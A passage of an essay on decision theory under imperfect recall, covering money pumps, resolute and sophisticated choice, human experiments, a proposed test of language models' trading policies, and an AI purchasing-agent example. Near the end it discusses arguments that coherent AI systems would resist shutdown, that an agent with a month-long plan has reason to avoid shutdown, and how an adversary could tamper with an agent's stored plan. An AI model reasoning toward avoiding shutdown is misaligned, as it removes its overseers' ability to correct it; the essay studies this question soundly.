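The two best plans are to continue only after left and answer "left", or to continue only after right and answer "right". Each is worth 2.5 on average. An agent that remembers its plan can infer the answer from the fact that it continued. An agent that has also forgotten its plan must guess, which yields either 3 or −6 and is worth −1.5 on average, so it does better to stop every time and collect 2.

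Changing the payoffs can remove the tie. In the original version of the game, a correct answer after right earns 4, and a wrong one loses only 2. The best plan is then to continue only after right, and this plan is worth 3. An agent that forgets the plan can work it out again and answer "right".

A fixed way of breaking ties has the same effect. The mother could list her plans alphabetically by the child who gets the treat after heads, and always follow the first fair plan on the list. Whatever she forgets, she arrives at plan 1 each time she thinks the problem through. The rule has to choose between whole plans, because if she applied it to single gifts and always chose the first name, Abigail would get the treat whichever way the coin landed.

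An agent with such a rule doesn't need to remember a particular decision, because the rule is a permanent feature of the agent. But it must remember the whole tree, including branches that chance has closed off, and solve the tree again at each node. Writing down the plan may be much less work.

An agent can also remember an instruction after forgetting the facts behind it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, imagine an officer who can see the battlefield but can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery. The officer can still tell the artillery whether to fire. In the guessing game, an agent that could carry just the word "left" or "right" past the point where it forgets would always continue and receive 3.

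### Where a plan can be stored

The six versions of resoluteness store the information in different places. The next table covers the case of an agent that planned to keep A in the Upfront pump but loses its record of the plan before the last offer.

| Version | Where the information sits | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | in a record of the plan | it has no plan to follow |
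| Second-order | in a record, backed by a wish to be steadfast | it doesn't know what to be steadfast about |
| Fine-grained | in a record that tells it which outcome keeps the plan | it can't tell the outcomes apart |
| Conservative | in a record that it uses only when it has no preference | it accepts C, as it would have anyway |
| Revision | in its changed preferences | it still refuses C |
| Constraint | in the options it has lost | it still can't accept C |

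Only the revision and constraint versions protect an agent that has forgotten everything about its plan. Under the constraint version, for example, the ropes would still hold Odysseus if he forgot that he had asked for them.

But an agent that stores its plan in this way has trouble knowing when to stop following it. If it still prefers A to C after the pump is over, it will refuse C in a later choice where nothing is at risk. Thoma suggests that an agent might adjust its preferences briefly, and only when they would cost it money. To do this, the agent needs some sign that the pump is over. A record of the plan is one such sign, and the end of the exploiter's offers might be another.

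### Losing one's place

So far the agents have known where they were in the tree. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who doesn't. He is in a bar, planning his trip home on a road with two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

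If he knew his position, he would pass the first exit, take the second and get 4. Without it, he has to behave the same way at both. Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1, so he does better to leave it to chance. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at an exit. His expected payoff is then

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The first term covers continuing once and then exiting, and the second covers continuing twice. The best value of *p* is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

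He knows his preferences, the starting menu and his plan, but these can't make up for losing track of his position in the sequence. Even the best plan gets him only a third of what he could have had.

Losing his position also creates a puzzle about keeping to the plan. He is certain to reach the first exit and has a two-thirds chance of reaching the second. It therefore seems reasonable, when he finds himself at an exit, to think there is a 3/5 chance that it is the first. Suppose he now reconsiders *p*, assuming that he will use the new value at any exit still to come. His expected payoff is

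(3/5)(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*p*).

His expected payoff, calculated at an exit, is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 under his original plan. So he wants to change the plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would reach an exit. If he made this change at both exits, his expected payoff for the whole drive would be only 1, less than the 4/3 he gets by keeping to the plan.

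Changing *p* also changes how likely he is to reach the second exit, and so what he should believe at an exit. The only plan he wouldn't want to change is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19, less than the plan he made in the bar.

So far, the policies have disagreed only for agents whose preferences are cyclic or violate independence. The driver, however, is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Piccione and Rubinstein note that an agent with perfect recall has no reason to later change a plan that was best at the start. The driver's case shows that this can fail when an agent doesn't know its position.

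Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that planning and acting involve different considerations but see no real conflict or paradox. They hold, according to Piccione and Rubinstein, that the driver at an exit controls only what he does there and should treat his behaviour at the other exit as given.

If the driver takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, he has no reason to depart from the original plan. Exiting now is worth (2/5) × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected value is also 1.6. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise concludes that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning the plan.

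Piccione and Rubinstein replied that a driver could plausibly think this way, but they saw no reason to rule out a driver who treats his decision now as a decision about both exits. Both sides agree that continuing with probability 2/3 is the best plan to make in the bar, but they disagree about whether the driver can have a good reason to revise it on the road.

An agent that doesn't know where it is in a sequence of decisions may also lose money, as Piccione and Rubinstein show in another example. Suppose a driver is equally likely to start on either of two roads. One road has a single exit and the other has two. All three exits look alike, and he never turns off. At every exit, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on the short road and costs him $1 if he is on the long one.

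Suppose he gives each road a probability of one half, however many exits it has. He then expects to gain five cents from the bet and accepts it every time. On the short road he wins $1.10, but on the long road he bets twice and loses $2, so he loses 45 cents on average. If he instead gives each of the three exits the same probability, he expects to lose money and refuses the bet.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of money pump", though it doesn't meet the usual definition because the loss isn't certain. The loss comes entirely from the driver's poor memory and his rule for forming beliefs, not from his preferences. If he could remember his first bet, he would know at the next exit that he was on the long road, and would refuse the second bet.

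### Do money pumps assume agents without memory?

People on internet forums often complain that money pump arguments assume an agent with no memory. They say an agent that remembers it could have kept A for free can just refuse to complete the pump. The complaint has some merit, because separability requires the agent to ignore everything it can no longer reach.

Some formal results use agents that have no separate memory of earlier decisions. In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, an agent's action can depend only on the time and the current state of the world, and only the final state has value. The agent can use its history only if the current state contains a record of it.

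Separability is a different assumption from a lack of memory. A sophisticated agent with perfect recall, for example, remembers every trade and still satisfies separability. An agent with no memory can escape the standard pump by following a fixed instruction never to swap B for A-minus. But it would also follow that instruction when B and A-minus were the only options it had ever had, so it would never act on its preference for A-minus. To refuse A-minus in the pump and accept it elsewhere, the agent needs information about the past and has to treat that information as relevant.

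The best-developed version of the complaint is Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley argues against the claim that advanced AI systems will behave like expected utility maximizers because they would otherwise be open to exploitation. He considers an agent that prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either. It might pass up A for a choice between B and A-minus, and then take A-minus. Thornley's proposed policy prevents this by forbidding the agent to choose anything it likes less than an option it previously turned down.

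The policy requires a record of the options the agent has turned down, but Thornley argues that it never makes the agent act against a preference. His proof assumes that the agent knows the decision tree, reasons backward, and has transitive preferences.

1. The agent goes on to the second node only if at least one outcome there is no worse, by its own preferences, than anything it is passing up. So the policy always leaves it something to choose.
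2. Suppose that the policy forbids one outcome, X, because the agent turned down something it prefers to X. Suppose that the policy also makes it take another outcome, Y, although it prefers X to Y.
3. By transitivity, the agent also prefers what it turned down to Y. The policy would then forbid Y too, which contradicts step 2.

Gustafsson replied in the forum that he wasn't assuming that agents have poor memories. He was making the same objection he makes to the conservative version of resoluteness, that a lost chance to have A is no reason to refuse A-minus later. He said his argument has two parts, a pump that relies on separability and a separate defence of separability, and that the second part excludes Thornley's policy. He also pointed out that avoiding the pump isn't enough to justify the policy, because an agent could avoid it just as well by ranking all its options.

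Gustafsson is right that the dispute isn't about how much an agent can remember. But his objection is weaker against Thornley than it would be against someone making a claim about rationality, because Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do. For that purpose, it is enough that an agent could follow the policy without acting against its preferences, even if rationality doesn't require it to.

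The policy is much less helpful to an agent with cyclic preferences, because Thornley's proof depends on transitivity. At node 3 of the standard pump, the agent has already turned down A, which it prefers to both B and A-minus, so the policy forbids both. An agent that looks ahead can avoid this by stopping at C.

In the Upfront pump, the policy lets the agent keep A. Once the agent has refused A-minus, the policy forbids it to take B, which it likes less than A-minus. Once it has refused B, the policy forbids it to take C, which it likes less than B. So the agent refuses all three offers and pays nothing. But it prefers C to A, and it refuses C at the last node only because of its record of having refused B.

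## Which policies do people and AI models follow in experiments?

Most experiments on people have used bets like Allais's rather than cyclic preferences. An expected utility maximizer who knows the decision tree makes the same choices under naive, sophisticated and resolute policies, so these experiments can distinguish the policies only in people who violate the independence axiom or dislike unknown odds.

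### One tree, three policies

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a tree in which each policy leads to different choices. With one set of prizes, the subject first chooses between two gambles. The first pays £31 with a 25% chance and £1 otherwise. The second has a 75% chance of ending with nothing and a 25% chance of leading to a choice between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50.

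At the start, a plan to gamble at the second choice gives a 20% chance of £50, and a plan to take the sure money gives a 25% chance of £30. Suppose a subject likes the plan to gamble best, but would take the sure £30 on reaching the second choice.

| Policy | First choice | Second choice | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | the risk | £30 | 25% chance of £30 |
| Sophisticated | the bet | – | 25% chance of £31, otherwise £1 |
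| Resolute | the risk | the gamble | 20% chance of £50 |

The naive subject gets a worse version of the bet, with the same odds but £1 less whether they win or lose.

A single choice is weak evidence of a person's policy, because people who answer the same question twice give different answers roughly 25–35% of the time. Hey and Lotito therefore gave 50 students at the University of York twelve decision trees and had them bid for the right to play each one. A sophisticated subject should bid less for a tree if they expect to abandon its best plan. Using a model in which people may distort probabilities, Hey and Lotito found which policy best fitted each student's bids and choices. They classed 25 students as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Among the 28 whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

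The finding that few subjects are sophisticated is better supported than the split between naive and resolute subjects. In Hey and Lotito's model, naive and resolute subjects make the same bids and first moves. They differ only in their choices after a chance move, so at most six choices per student help distinguish the two types. Because the answers are so noisy, some students are probably mislabelled.

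### Dividing €40 twice

*Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Panaccione, 2009) uses a design that separates naive from resolute choice more often. In each of 27 problems, 71 subjects in Rome divided €40 between left and right, knowing the chances of each. A random draw selected one side, and the subject lost the money on the other. The subject then divided the remaining money between left and right, again knowing the chances, and a second draw selected a side.

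The next table shows what each policy requires in one of these problems for a moderately risk-averse person who overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Left has a 60% chance of coming up at the first stage and, if it does, an 80% chance of coming up at the second.

| Policy | Puts on left at first | Puts on left again |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 |
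| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 |

The resolute policy fitted best for 39 of the 71 subjects, but for 35 subjects no policy fitted significantly better than the others at the 5% level. Of the remaining 36, 22 were resolute, 6 sophisticated, 6 myopic and 2 naive. Hey and Panaccione also tested their method on simulated subjects. It never mislabelled a naive or resolute subject, but it mislabelled 30 of 100 myopic ones, 12 of them as resolute.

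In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues repeated the experiment in Bari without telling students the chances. Students had to judge the proportions by watching a box of flickering squares in two colours. One group played for money and the other didn't. This version had a category for expected utility maximizers, whose choices can't reveal which policy they follow, but no separate naive category.

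| Experiment | Naive | Myopic | Sophisticated | Resolute | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 25 | – | 5 | 20 | – |
| Hey and Panaccione | 9 | 7 | 16 | 39 | – |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid | – | 3 | 1 | 21 | 33 |
| Caferra and colleagues, unpaid | – | 5 | 0 | 14 | 39 |

Only a minority choose sophisticatedly in every experiment, although economists usually assume sophisticated choice when they model people whose preferences change over time. The large number of resolute subjects surprised Hey and his co-authors in both York and Rome. Hey and Lotito suggest that their students had time to work out a plan, since they spent 15 minutes on each set of four trees and could practise as much as they liked.

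In these experiments, a subject is called resolute if their later choices match the plan that looked best at the start. McClennen's sense of the word also requires that they turn down something they want more at the time. The choices alone don't show this, because Machina's agent, which counts the risks it has already borne, would make the same choices without wanting anything else more.

### Before the draw and after it

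Raiffa asked whether a choice made just before a draw should differ from one made just after it. Timing independence is the assumption that it makes no difference. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested this assumption and three other principles, using real money and choices similar to Allais's, and only timing independence failed. Hey and Paradiso also found evidence against it in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, by comparing people's preferences for three problems that differed only in when the uncertainty ended.

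This result counts against resolute choice, because a resolute person would choose after the draw what they would have committed to before it. It can't distinguish naive from sophisticated choice, because a subject who chooses only after the draw has no earlier choice in which to use foresight. Some subjects may also value a two-stage lottery differently from a single lottery with the same odds, as Bradley and Stefánsson recommend. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tests for this separately and finds that it depends on how high the probabilities are.

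*Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) later tested the effect of past risks directly. People in Nottingham were offered a choice between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. Some got the choice immediately. Others first had to survive either one risk or a series of six, with a 25% chance of getting through in both cases. Each person made only one choice for real money, so no other paid task could influence it.

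| Risks before the choice | People who started | People who reached the choice | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 48 | 48 | 56% |
| one | 162 | 50 | 48% |
| six | 167 | 46 | 52% |

Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Yet many of these people had preferences that would lead Machina's agent to take past risks into account. In hypothetical questions afterwards, 53% preferred an 80% chance of £12 to a sure £8, but when both chances were divided by twenty, 88% preferred a 4% chance of £12 to a 5% chance of £8. An agent that counted the risks it had survived would treat the real choice more like the second question, and so gamble more often. Only 4 of the 144 people who made a choice mentioned anything that had happened earlier when asked to explain it.

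These results are hard to reconcile with the large resolute groups in York and Rome. If 40% of the survivors in Nottingham had been resolute, as in York, and the hypothetical answers are a fair guide to what they would have planned, the share who gambled should have risen by about 14 percentage points after a risk. It fell by 6. The calculation is rough because there were fewer than a hundred survivors, but it suggests that resolute choice depends on the setting.

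One likely reason is that people in the Nottingham experiment had little occasion to make a plan. Their only decision before the risk was which squares to click on a screen. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against Machina's account than against McClennen's. Machina's agent counts past risks even without a plan, but people who can keep to a plan, as McClennen's agent does, may not have made one.

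### A bet on odd and even cards

People's dislike of unknown odds gives another way to test whether they stick to their first choice. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, used a bag of 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd cards, 33 were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The even cards had the same mix. Each of 157 subjects in Rotterdam chose one colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even, for a prize of €10.

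A bet on blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even wins with exactly 67 cards, however many are blue. A bet on red in both cases wins with 66. A subject who dislikes unknown odds should therefore prefer the blue-and-yellow bet. But once they learn that the card is odd, their bet is on blue, which has unknown odds, so they may want to switch to red. Jaffray's coin toss has the same structure.

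The experimenters announced whether the card was odd or even and let everyone choose again. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who had picked a mixed blue-and-yellow bet, 17 switched to red and 4 kept their colour. Among all 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% broke dynamic consistency. Only 26% broke consequentialism in the narrow sense, tested by comparing the second choice with the choice in a similar bet that had no history.

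Some of this switching probably has nothing to do with ambiguity, since 21% of the ambiguity-neutral subjects also violated dynamic consistency. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* rejects, for more than half of its subjects, the hypothesis that they update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Some people may therefore change a bet because they misinterpret new information.

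The Rotterdam experiment also can't show which policy subjects follow, because they didn't know they would get a second choice. They had no reason to predict what they would choose later, as a sophisticated chooser would, or to prepare to resist temptation, as a resolute chooser would. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest announcing the second choice in advance to find out whether people are naive, sophisticated or resolute.

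### People who stop paying

None of these experiments ran a money pump on people with cyclic preferences. In 2016, Arkes and colleagues reviewed evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly. This evidence doesn't show which policy people follow either, because a person who stops trading after losing some money may have started looking ahead, resolved not to trade again, or changed their preferences.

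Gustafsson thinks such evidence does not affect his argument about rationality, which requires only one possible situation in which the preferences would make a person pay.

### Cycles in a language model's answers

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that large language models' choices must form cycles because of how the models are designed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system outputs the most likely word or samples one according to those probabilities. When someone asks it to choose between two options, it gives an answer likely to follow the question. Goldstein contrasts this with an agent, which picks the option that best satisfies its desires given its beliefs.

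A model's answers could form a cycle if it is uncertain which ranking is right. Suppose it assigns equal probability to three rankings of A, B and C, which match the tenant's rankings of the three flats on rent, size and location. Each comparison in the tenant's cycle holds in two of the three rankings, so the model's more likely answers form the same cycle.

The argument assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent across questions and that the model is uncertain which options are preferable. It seems doubtful that the second assumption holds for every model. If training led a model to put nearly all its probability on one ranking, its most likely answers would follow that ranking, so they wouldn't form a cycle.

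Goldstein's result mainly concerns questions put to a model in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the model has its earlier answers as input, so it may be able to avoid contradicting them. Goldstein therefore distinguishes between treating the underlying model as an agent and treating the model within one conversation as an agent.

A preference cycle across separate conversations shows that a model's answers are inconsistent, but not which policy it would follow in a known series of trades. Each conversation mentions only one offer, so a myopic, naive, sophisticated or resolute agent would give the same answer. All four would therefore lose money to a pump that offered one trade per conversation.

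### A test that separates the policies

To identify a model's policy, an experimenter has to tell the model about the whole series of offers in advance and vary what it can remember. The standard and Upfront pumps would work well together, because they exploit agents with different policies.

1. Ask the model to compare each pair of outcomes in many fresh conversations, changing the order in which the options appear. Continue only if it reliably shows the cycle and the preferences about A-minus that the pumps need.
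2. Describe the whole tree before the first offer.
3. In half the runs, keep the record of earlier offers, choices and any plan. In the other half, start a new conversation at each node and tell the model only what it holds and which offers can still come.
4. Separately, offer the choices from the last node of each pump to a model that has had no earlier offers.

The runs without a record must leave out the parts of the tree that the model can no longer reach, because a model with a fixed way of choosing between plans could otherwise use them to work out its original plan. If the model uses the uncovered-choice rule for larger menus, the policies then predict the following outcomes.

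| Pump | Record kept? | Myopic | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | yes | A-minus | A, C or A-minus | C | A, B or C, as planned |
| Standard | no | A-minus | A, C or A-minus | C | A, C or A-minus |
| Upfront | yes | C | B or C | A-minus | A, B or C, as planned |
| Upfront | no | C | B or C | A-minus | B or C |

Only a resolute model with the record should end with B in the standard pump or A in the Upfront pump. With or without the record, a myopic model should pay in only one of the two pumps, and a sophisticated model only in the other.

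A naive model could produce the same results as a myopic one by aiming for B in the standard pump and C in the Upfront pump. Asking for the model's plan before the first offer would help distinguish them, since a naive model would name B and then abandon it. But Hey and Lotito warn that asking people for a plan may prompt them to make one, and that people have no incentive to report it honestly. Forcing people to follow their stated plan would turn the problem into one of precommitment. The same concerns apply to models, so some runs should omit the question.

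A model trained on text about money pumps might refuse every offer. In the Upfront pump it would then keep A, just as a resolute model would. The separate choices in step 4 distinguish the two, because a resolute model with the right preferences would trade A for C when that was the only offer, while a model that refuses every offer would not.

The experimenter would need many runs, because models can answer the same question differently each time. If models departed from their policies 10% of the time at each node, a resolute model that planned for A would keep it in about 73% of runs of the Upfront pump with a record, and a myopic model would keep it in about 8%. An experimenter can also copy a conversation at any node and continue it repeatedly, with or without the earlier steps. In Nottingham, 96 of the 329 people who faced the risks reached the choice, and each of them could make it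 only once.

If a model has no stable preference cycle, the experimenter could ask it to trade for a client who has one, such as the tenant. That would show how the model acts on preferences it has been given, which may differ from how it acts on its own preferences. If the model has the Allais preferences, the experimenter could instead use the lock-in scheme, which needs no cycle and also exploits sophisticated choosers but not resolute ones.

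## What follows for AI agents that can recall or keep to past plans?

For about fifteen years, people working on AI safety have used money-pump arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Elliott Thornley sets out and attacks this reasoning in *There are no coherence theorems*.

1. An agent whose choices don't fit expected utility maximization is liable to give up something it values and gain nothing in return.
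2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't do that.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximizers.

People who accept the conclusion often add that such systems will gather power and resources and resist being shut down. But the argument fails if an agent can keep its unusual preferences and avoid the losses by sticking to a plan.

### Gaps in the argument

Step 1 requires a money pump for every axiom of expected utility theory, but continuity doesn't quite have one. Someone violates continuity if they would like a second candy bar but wouldn't accept even the smallest risk of sudden death to get it. Gustafsson shows that such a person would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk, and he calls this almost a money-pump argument. It falls short because the person gets something for the money, though very little.

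Money pumps exist for cyclic preferences and for the Allais preferences, but they don't work on resolute agents. Gustafsson excludes such agents by appealing to separability, which he treats as a claim about which choices are rational. Predicting how an advanced AI agent will behave requires a different claim, that options it can no longer reach won't affect what it does. Thornley finds that claim implausible. An agent that followed his rule of refusing anything it liked less than an option it had turned down would be a counterexample, and nothing seems to prevent an advanced system from working that way.

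Gustafsson replied that he didn't see why separability would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. Thornley answered that most people don't satisfy separability, and that AI systems may remember their past decisions better than people do. The Rotterdam card experiment doesn't clearly support his claim about people, since most of its ambiguity-averse subjects ignored a bet's history. But his argument doesn't depend on what most people do, because Step 1 is about every agent that departs from expected utility, and one workable design is enough to refute it.

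Step 2 is doubtful too. Commenters on Thornley's post asked who would run a money pump on a superintelligent system, since these schemes seem unlikely to arise without an adversary. One added that an agent must give up some of its preferences to become unexploitable, and it may not want to. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, but not all of them go bankrupt.

### Maximizing over whole courses of action

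A defender of the argument can say that the plan-keeping agent was maximizing utility all along. A resolute agent that planned for B in the standard pump refuses A-minus at node 3, but would choose it over B in a fresh choice. No assignment of utilities to the contracts alone fits both choices, because the first requires u(B) > u(A-minus) and the second requires the reverse. The conflict disappears if utilities are assigned to whole courses of action. "B, after passing up A" can then rank above "A-minus, after passing up A", while plain A-minus ranks above plain B.

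Defining utilities over whole histories preserves the conclusion but makes it trivial, because such utilities can fit any behaviour. A commenter on *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* credits Rohin Shah with making this point about AI.

The redescription predicts behaviour only if we also say which differences between courses matter to the agent. If they matter only through the starting menu and the uncovered-choice rule, we can predict that the agent will refuse A-minus whenever A was on the starting menu, and accept it when the menu held only B and A-minus. These predictions come from the rule for making plans, and calling the agent a utility maximizer adds nothing to them.

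A single run can be misleading. An agent that ends the standard pump with B looks like a maximizer that ranks B first, until someone offers it a direct choice between A and B and it takes A. Thornley describes a similar test for agents that can't rank some options. Such an agent might choose A over B, then swap A for B, then refuse to swap B for A plus a dollar. The first two choices show that it prefers neither. If it were indifferent, it would have accepted the last swap to gain the dollar, so it must be unable to rank them. The test works only if the agent cares about the options and the dollar, and not about the order of the swaps.

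Redescribing the agent as having utilities over whole courses of action doesn't bring back the prediction that it will resist shutdown, because those utilities could favour courses in which it lets people switch it off. But an agent with a month-long plan has a reason to avoid shutdown during that month, whether or not its preferences are cyclic. One commenter on Thornley's post gave a more modest version of the usual prediction, which a resolute agent fits quite well: advanced systems will be coherent enough that we can't count on their incoherence to shut them down.

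Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, with preferences only between courses of the same length. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer course, and he argues that it could still be useful.

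### Three suppliers, three sessions

Suppose a firm tells its AI purchasing agent to prefer whichever supplier is better on at least two of price, delivery time and quality, and to prefer the cheaper of two otherwise identical deals. The three suppliers rank like the tenant's three flats, so the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The firm has a contract with supplier A. On Monday a broker offers to switch it to C. On Tuesday he will offer to switch it from C to B, and on Wednesday from B back to A for a $200 fee, which is too small to change the firm's preference between any two suppliers. If the firm refuses an offer, the broker makes no more. This is the standard money pump, where A-minus is having A but being $200 poorer.

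The agent handles each day in a new session. A language model starts a session with only what the surrounding software gives it, so Monday's choices can affect Tuesday's session only through what the software has kept. In this example, the agent always sees which contract is in force, what the broker is offering and which offers can still come. The firm can choose among four set-ups for everything else.

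| Set-up | Policies it permits | Where the firm ends up |
|---|---|---|
| No record | myopic, naive or sophisticated | myopic: A-minus; naive: A, C or A-minus; sophisticated: C |
| A record the agent doesn't use | the same three | the same |
| A record of options passed up | resolute choice without a saved plan, or Thornley's rule | A, B or C under resolute choice; A or C under Thornley's rule |
| A saved plan the agent must follow | resolute | A, B or C, as planned |

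Without a record, the firm depends on the agent's foresight, which requires every session to include the broker's schedule. Even a sophisticated agent is safe only from this broker. A different broker who ran the Upfront pump, asking for the $200 on Monday and offering B and C afterwards, would get his fee.

A record helps an agent only if its later sessions give the record some weight. Suppose that on Monday a sophisticated agent considers leaving itself a note to take B on Tuesday and refuse the fee on Wednesday. It can predict that Wednesday's session would read the note, look at the two deals still open and pay anyway, so writing the note would be pointless. A record the agent doesn't use can still help the firm's accountant, who can see on Thursday that the agent paid $200 for a contract the firm already had.

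A record of the options passed up is more useful. By Wednesday it lists A and C, and B and A-minus are still open, so the agent can compare all the starting options again. Under the uncovered-choice rule, it must then refuse A-minus, because A covers it. Thornley's rule takes effect a day earlier. If the agent switched to C on Monday, it passed up A, which it prefers to B, so the rule forbids B on Tuesday and the firm stays with C.

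If the firm never clears the record, Thornley's rule stops the agent from buying from anyone once it has passed up each supplier at some time. It can't buy from A because it passed up C, from B because it passed up A, or from C because it passed up B. Thornley designed the rule for agents that can't rank some options, and for them the effect is milder. He concedes that such an agent could end up choosing as if it could rank everything, but only after turning down a wide enough range of options, which might never happen.

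The firm has to decide when one negotiation ends and the next begins, which is a practical version of Hammond's worry about where a decision tree begins. Clearing the record every night amounts to keeping no record, but if the firm waits too long to clear it, last year's offers will constrain this year's purchases.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a related rule, also for agents that can't rank all their options. The agent picks one of the plans it now finds acceptable, provided that no other plan in that set strictly dominated it earlier. The post proves that an agent combining this rule with backward induction avoids sure losses, even under uncertainty. The agent must remember earlier plans as well as the deals it turned down.

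With a saved plan, the agent can choose B on Monday and store three instructions: switch to C, switch to B, refuse the third offer. The firm can enforce them by training or instructing the agent to follow stored plans, or by having the ordering system reject anything that isn't in the plan. The firm ends up with B either way, but with the second method the agent has no decision to make in Wednesday's session.

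Both of the set-ups that reliably protect the firm also require it to protect its record of past choices or its plan from tampering. Thornley's rule would forbid every real deal if the broker could add a false entry for a passed-up supplier better than all the others, and a broker who could edit the plan could add his fee to it.

### Installing a policy that may be irrational

Gustafsson asks whether a rational agent would refuse A-minus on Wednesday. The firm only wants to know whether its agent will refuse it, and a designer can make the agent keep to its plan without settling whether doing so is rational. Avoiding loss is different from choosing rationally. If Gustafsson is right, an agent that prefers A-minus but follows its plan saves $200 by making an irrational choice. In the Upfront pump, a sophisticated agent loses $200 although, on his view, its choice is rational given its preferences.

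Some of Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice weaken when the agent is software. He doubts that planning can make a person unable to deviate, but an ordering system that rejects unplanned purchases does remove the option. The designer set this restriction before Monday, so the agent never has to decide whether committing to a plan is worthwhile. But Gustafsson can still say that the agent then faces a different decision tree from the one in the pump. The restriction protects the firm's money, but it doesn't show that an agent with cyclic preferences can handle the original problem.

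His point that an agent could avoid the pump just as well by ranking its options applies fully here. The firm could give each supplier a weighted score for price, delivery and quality, which would remove the cycle and the agent's need for a record. The firm would then have to decide how many dollars a day's delay is worth, which it could avoid doing under the two-out-of-three rule. With three suppliers, scoring is probably the better solution.

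Completing an agent's preferences may be impractical when it has thousands of options. Commenters on Thornley's post noted that an agent might have to think a hundred times as long to settle every comparison, and that settling them arbitrarily could create cyclic preferences, which the standard money pump exploits.

An agent that can change its own instructions might also make itself keep to its plans. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Wei Dai asks whether an agent free to adopt any decision theory would keep the one it has. He thinks a sophisticated agent would not, because it can foresee cases where it would do better as a different kind of agent. Another commenter agrees that sophistication may undermine itself, but thinks the answer could depend on how one interprets the policies. The Upfront pump supports Dai, because a sophisticated agent that could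 bind its later sessions to a plan for free would do that on Monday instead of paying $200. Whether an AI agent is sophisticated or resolute may therefore depend on both how its designers trained it to choose and what it can write to its own memory.

### What binding plans cost

Suppose the agent planned for supplier B, which goes bankrupt on Tuesday night. If the agent still follows its saved plan and refuses Wednesday's offer, it saves $200 but leaves the firm without a supplier. If such a failure has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the firm $50,000, following the plan literally costs $500 on average, more than the fee it avoids.

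Resolute choice doesn't require rigidity, because a full plan also covers what to do after chance events. If Monday's tree had included the bankruptcy, the plan would have been to refuse A-minus unless B had failed. An agent that paid the $200 after B failed would be keeping to that plan. An agent becomes rigid when it stores a short list of instructions instead of a full plan, or when its tree leaves out a possibility.

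No decision tree includes every possible event, so the agent needs some way to reopen a plan. But it shouldn't plan again whenever something unexpected happens, because the broker could then trigger a new plan with some trivial piece of news. On Wednesday only B and A-minus are left, and an agent that plans afresh from those two will pay.

A better test is whether the news would have changed Monday's plan if the agent had known on Monday that it might come. A possible bankruptcy would have changed the plan, but a possible change of address at the broker's office would not. To apply this test, the agent needs a record of the options it had at the start as well as the plan. Storing only a list of instructions takes the least storage, but it gives the agent no way to tell when to stop following them.

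Plans also depend on what the agent knew when it made them. A commenter on *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* argues that an agent's initial beliefs stop being a useful guide long before it knows enough to commit to anything forever. He thinks this is especially true around other agents, because they make the world much more complicated.

An agent that binds itself to a plan can miss a good deal. Suppose a buyer values some goods at $120 and a seller can supply them for $70. Before they meet, the buyer's agent binds itself to pay no more than $90, and the seller's agent binds itself to accept no less than $100, each expecting the other to give way. They make no deal, though any price between $70 and $120 would have suited both.

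More intelligence might not solve this. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues, in its author's comments, that smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share for themselves. It isn't obvious which ability will grow faster. A purchasing agent that deals with other committed agents may therefore do better with plans that expire, or that leave the price open until it has heard from the other side.

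### The plan one would have made

To decide whether to reopen a plan, the agent works out what it would have planned on Monday with a fuller list of possibilities. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai invented, applies the same idea to every choice. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that the agent looks for the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to each thing it might observe. It judges policies by the beliefs it had before observing anything.

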